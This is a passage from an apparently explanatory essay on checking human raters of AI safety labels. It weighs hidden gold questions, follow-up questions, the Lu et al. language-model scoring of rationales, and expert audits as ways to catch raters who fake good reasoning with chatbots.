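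Hidden gold questions catch raters whose writing has improved more than their judgment. Suppose an honest high scorer is right 79% of the time and a rater who fakes the same score is right 61% of the time. Flagging anyone who gets 13 or fewer of 20 gold questions right would catch 72% of the fakers but also flag 11% of the honest raters. More questions would reduce both kinds of mistake, but a developer with that many gold labels may not need the rationales.

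Even so, scoring raters on both accuracy and reasoning seems to limit the damage. The tournament's hybrid group was about as persuasive as the reasoning group, and its individual members forecast about as accurately as people who were held accountable only for accuracy. If a developer wants good written reasons for some other purpose, such as training text, scoring raters on both is probably the safest way to get them.

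Follow-up questions test whether a rater read the item. After B calls the paracetamol answer safe, the developer could ask, "What medicine is the user already taking?" This takes a few seconds, and the comprehension check in the drone survey suggests that even an easy question catches some careless people. That check would also have failed 9% of the participants who showed no sign of using AI. A rater determined to cheat can paste the follow-up question into the chatbot too. A live conversation would be harder to fake but would cost far more than the label.

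Asking for facts about the item has a different advantage, because a rater may have to examine the item to produce them. B can write "however" without checking anything, but can hardly explain that the cold remedy may contain paracetamol without seeing why the answer is unsafe. The developer still has to check the facts, or Rater D's false claim about decongestants will earn as much credit as C's true one. Chatbots weaken this protection too, because they can supply relevant facts about almost any conversation.

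Another approach rewards raters whose text helps to predict what a colleague wrote about the same item. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, use a language model to make the predictions. If $t_i$ is the rater's text, $t_j$ the colleague's text and $s$ a short synopsis of the item, one version of their method in effect gives the rater a score of

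$$\log p(t_j \mid t_i, s) - \log p(t_j \mid s)$$

A rater who only repeats the synopsis earns almost nothing, because the model can already use the synopsis to predict the colleague's text. Under certain assumptions, including that the model predicts well, a rater does best by making an effort and answering honestly as long as the others do the same, and the scoring needs no gold labels.

Lu and colleagues tested this on reviews of research papers, using each paper's abstract as the synopsis. In 500 trials, replacing a human review with one written by GPT-4 lowered the score by 5.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 14.7. The changes roughly followed a bell curve, which implies that the GPT-4 review would score higher than the human one about 36% of the time. Averaging over 20 independent items would reduce that to about 5%, so the method could help to judge a rater but not a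 single label. Newer models may write reviews that are harder to tell from human ones, and the researchers didn't test people who were trying to raise their scores.

For safety labels, the method would penalise C, because a remark about cold remedies doesn't help anyone predict that A will write "standard painkiller, standard dose". Widespread chatbot use could also reverse the incentive. In the drone survey, suspected machine-written answers were more similar to each other in meaning than the other answers were (0.54 compared with 0.35, where 1 means identical). Two raters who used the same chatbot might predict each other's text better than two honest raters would. A developer could try adding a chatbot's rationale to the synopsis, so that raters earn credit only for what the chatbot left out, but Lu and colleagues tested only abstracts.

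The last option is to use rationales only for audits. In Frankel and Kartik's model, raters don't game a score that has no weight, so their text is most informative when nothing depends on it. A developer could collect rationales without using them to set pay or weights, and have an expert check the labels with the weakest reasons. The developer would lose the benefit of weighting, which the earlier calculations suggest is usually small, and would have to pay for the expert's time.

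An audit would probably catch A's label, because its thin rationale would prompt someone to look again. It might miss B's label, which is just as wrong but has a rationale that reads well. The developer should therefore also send the expert a random sample of labels whose rationales score well.
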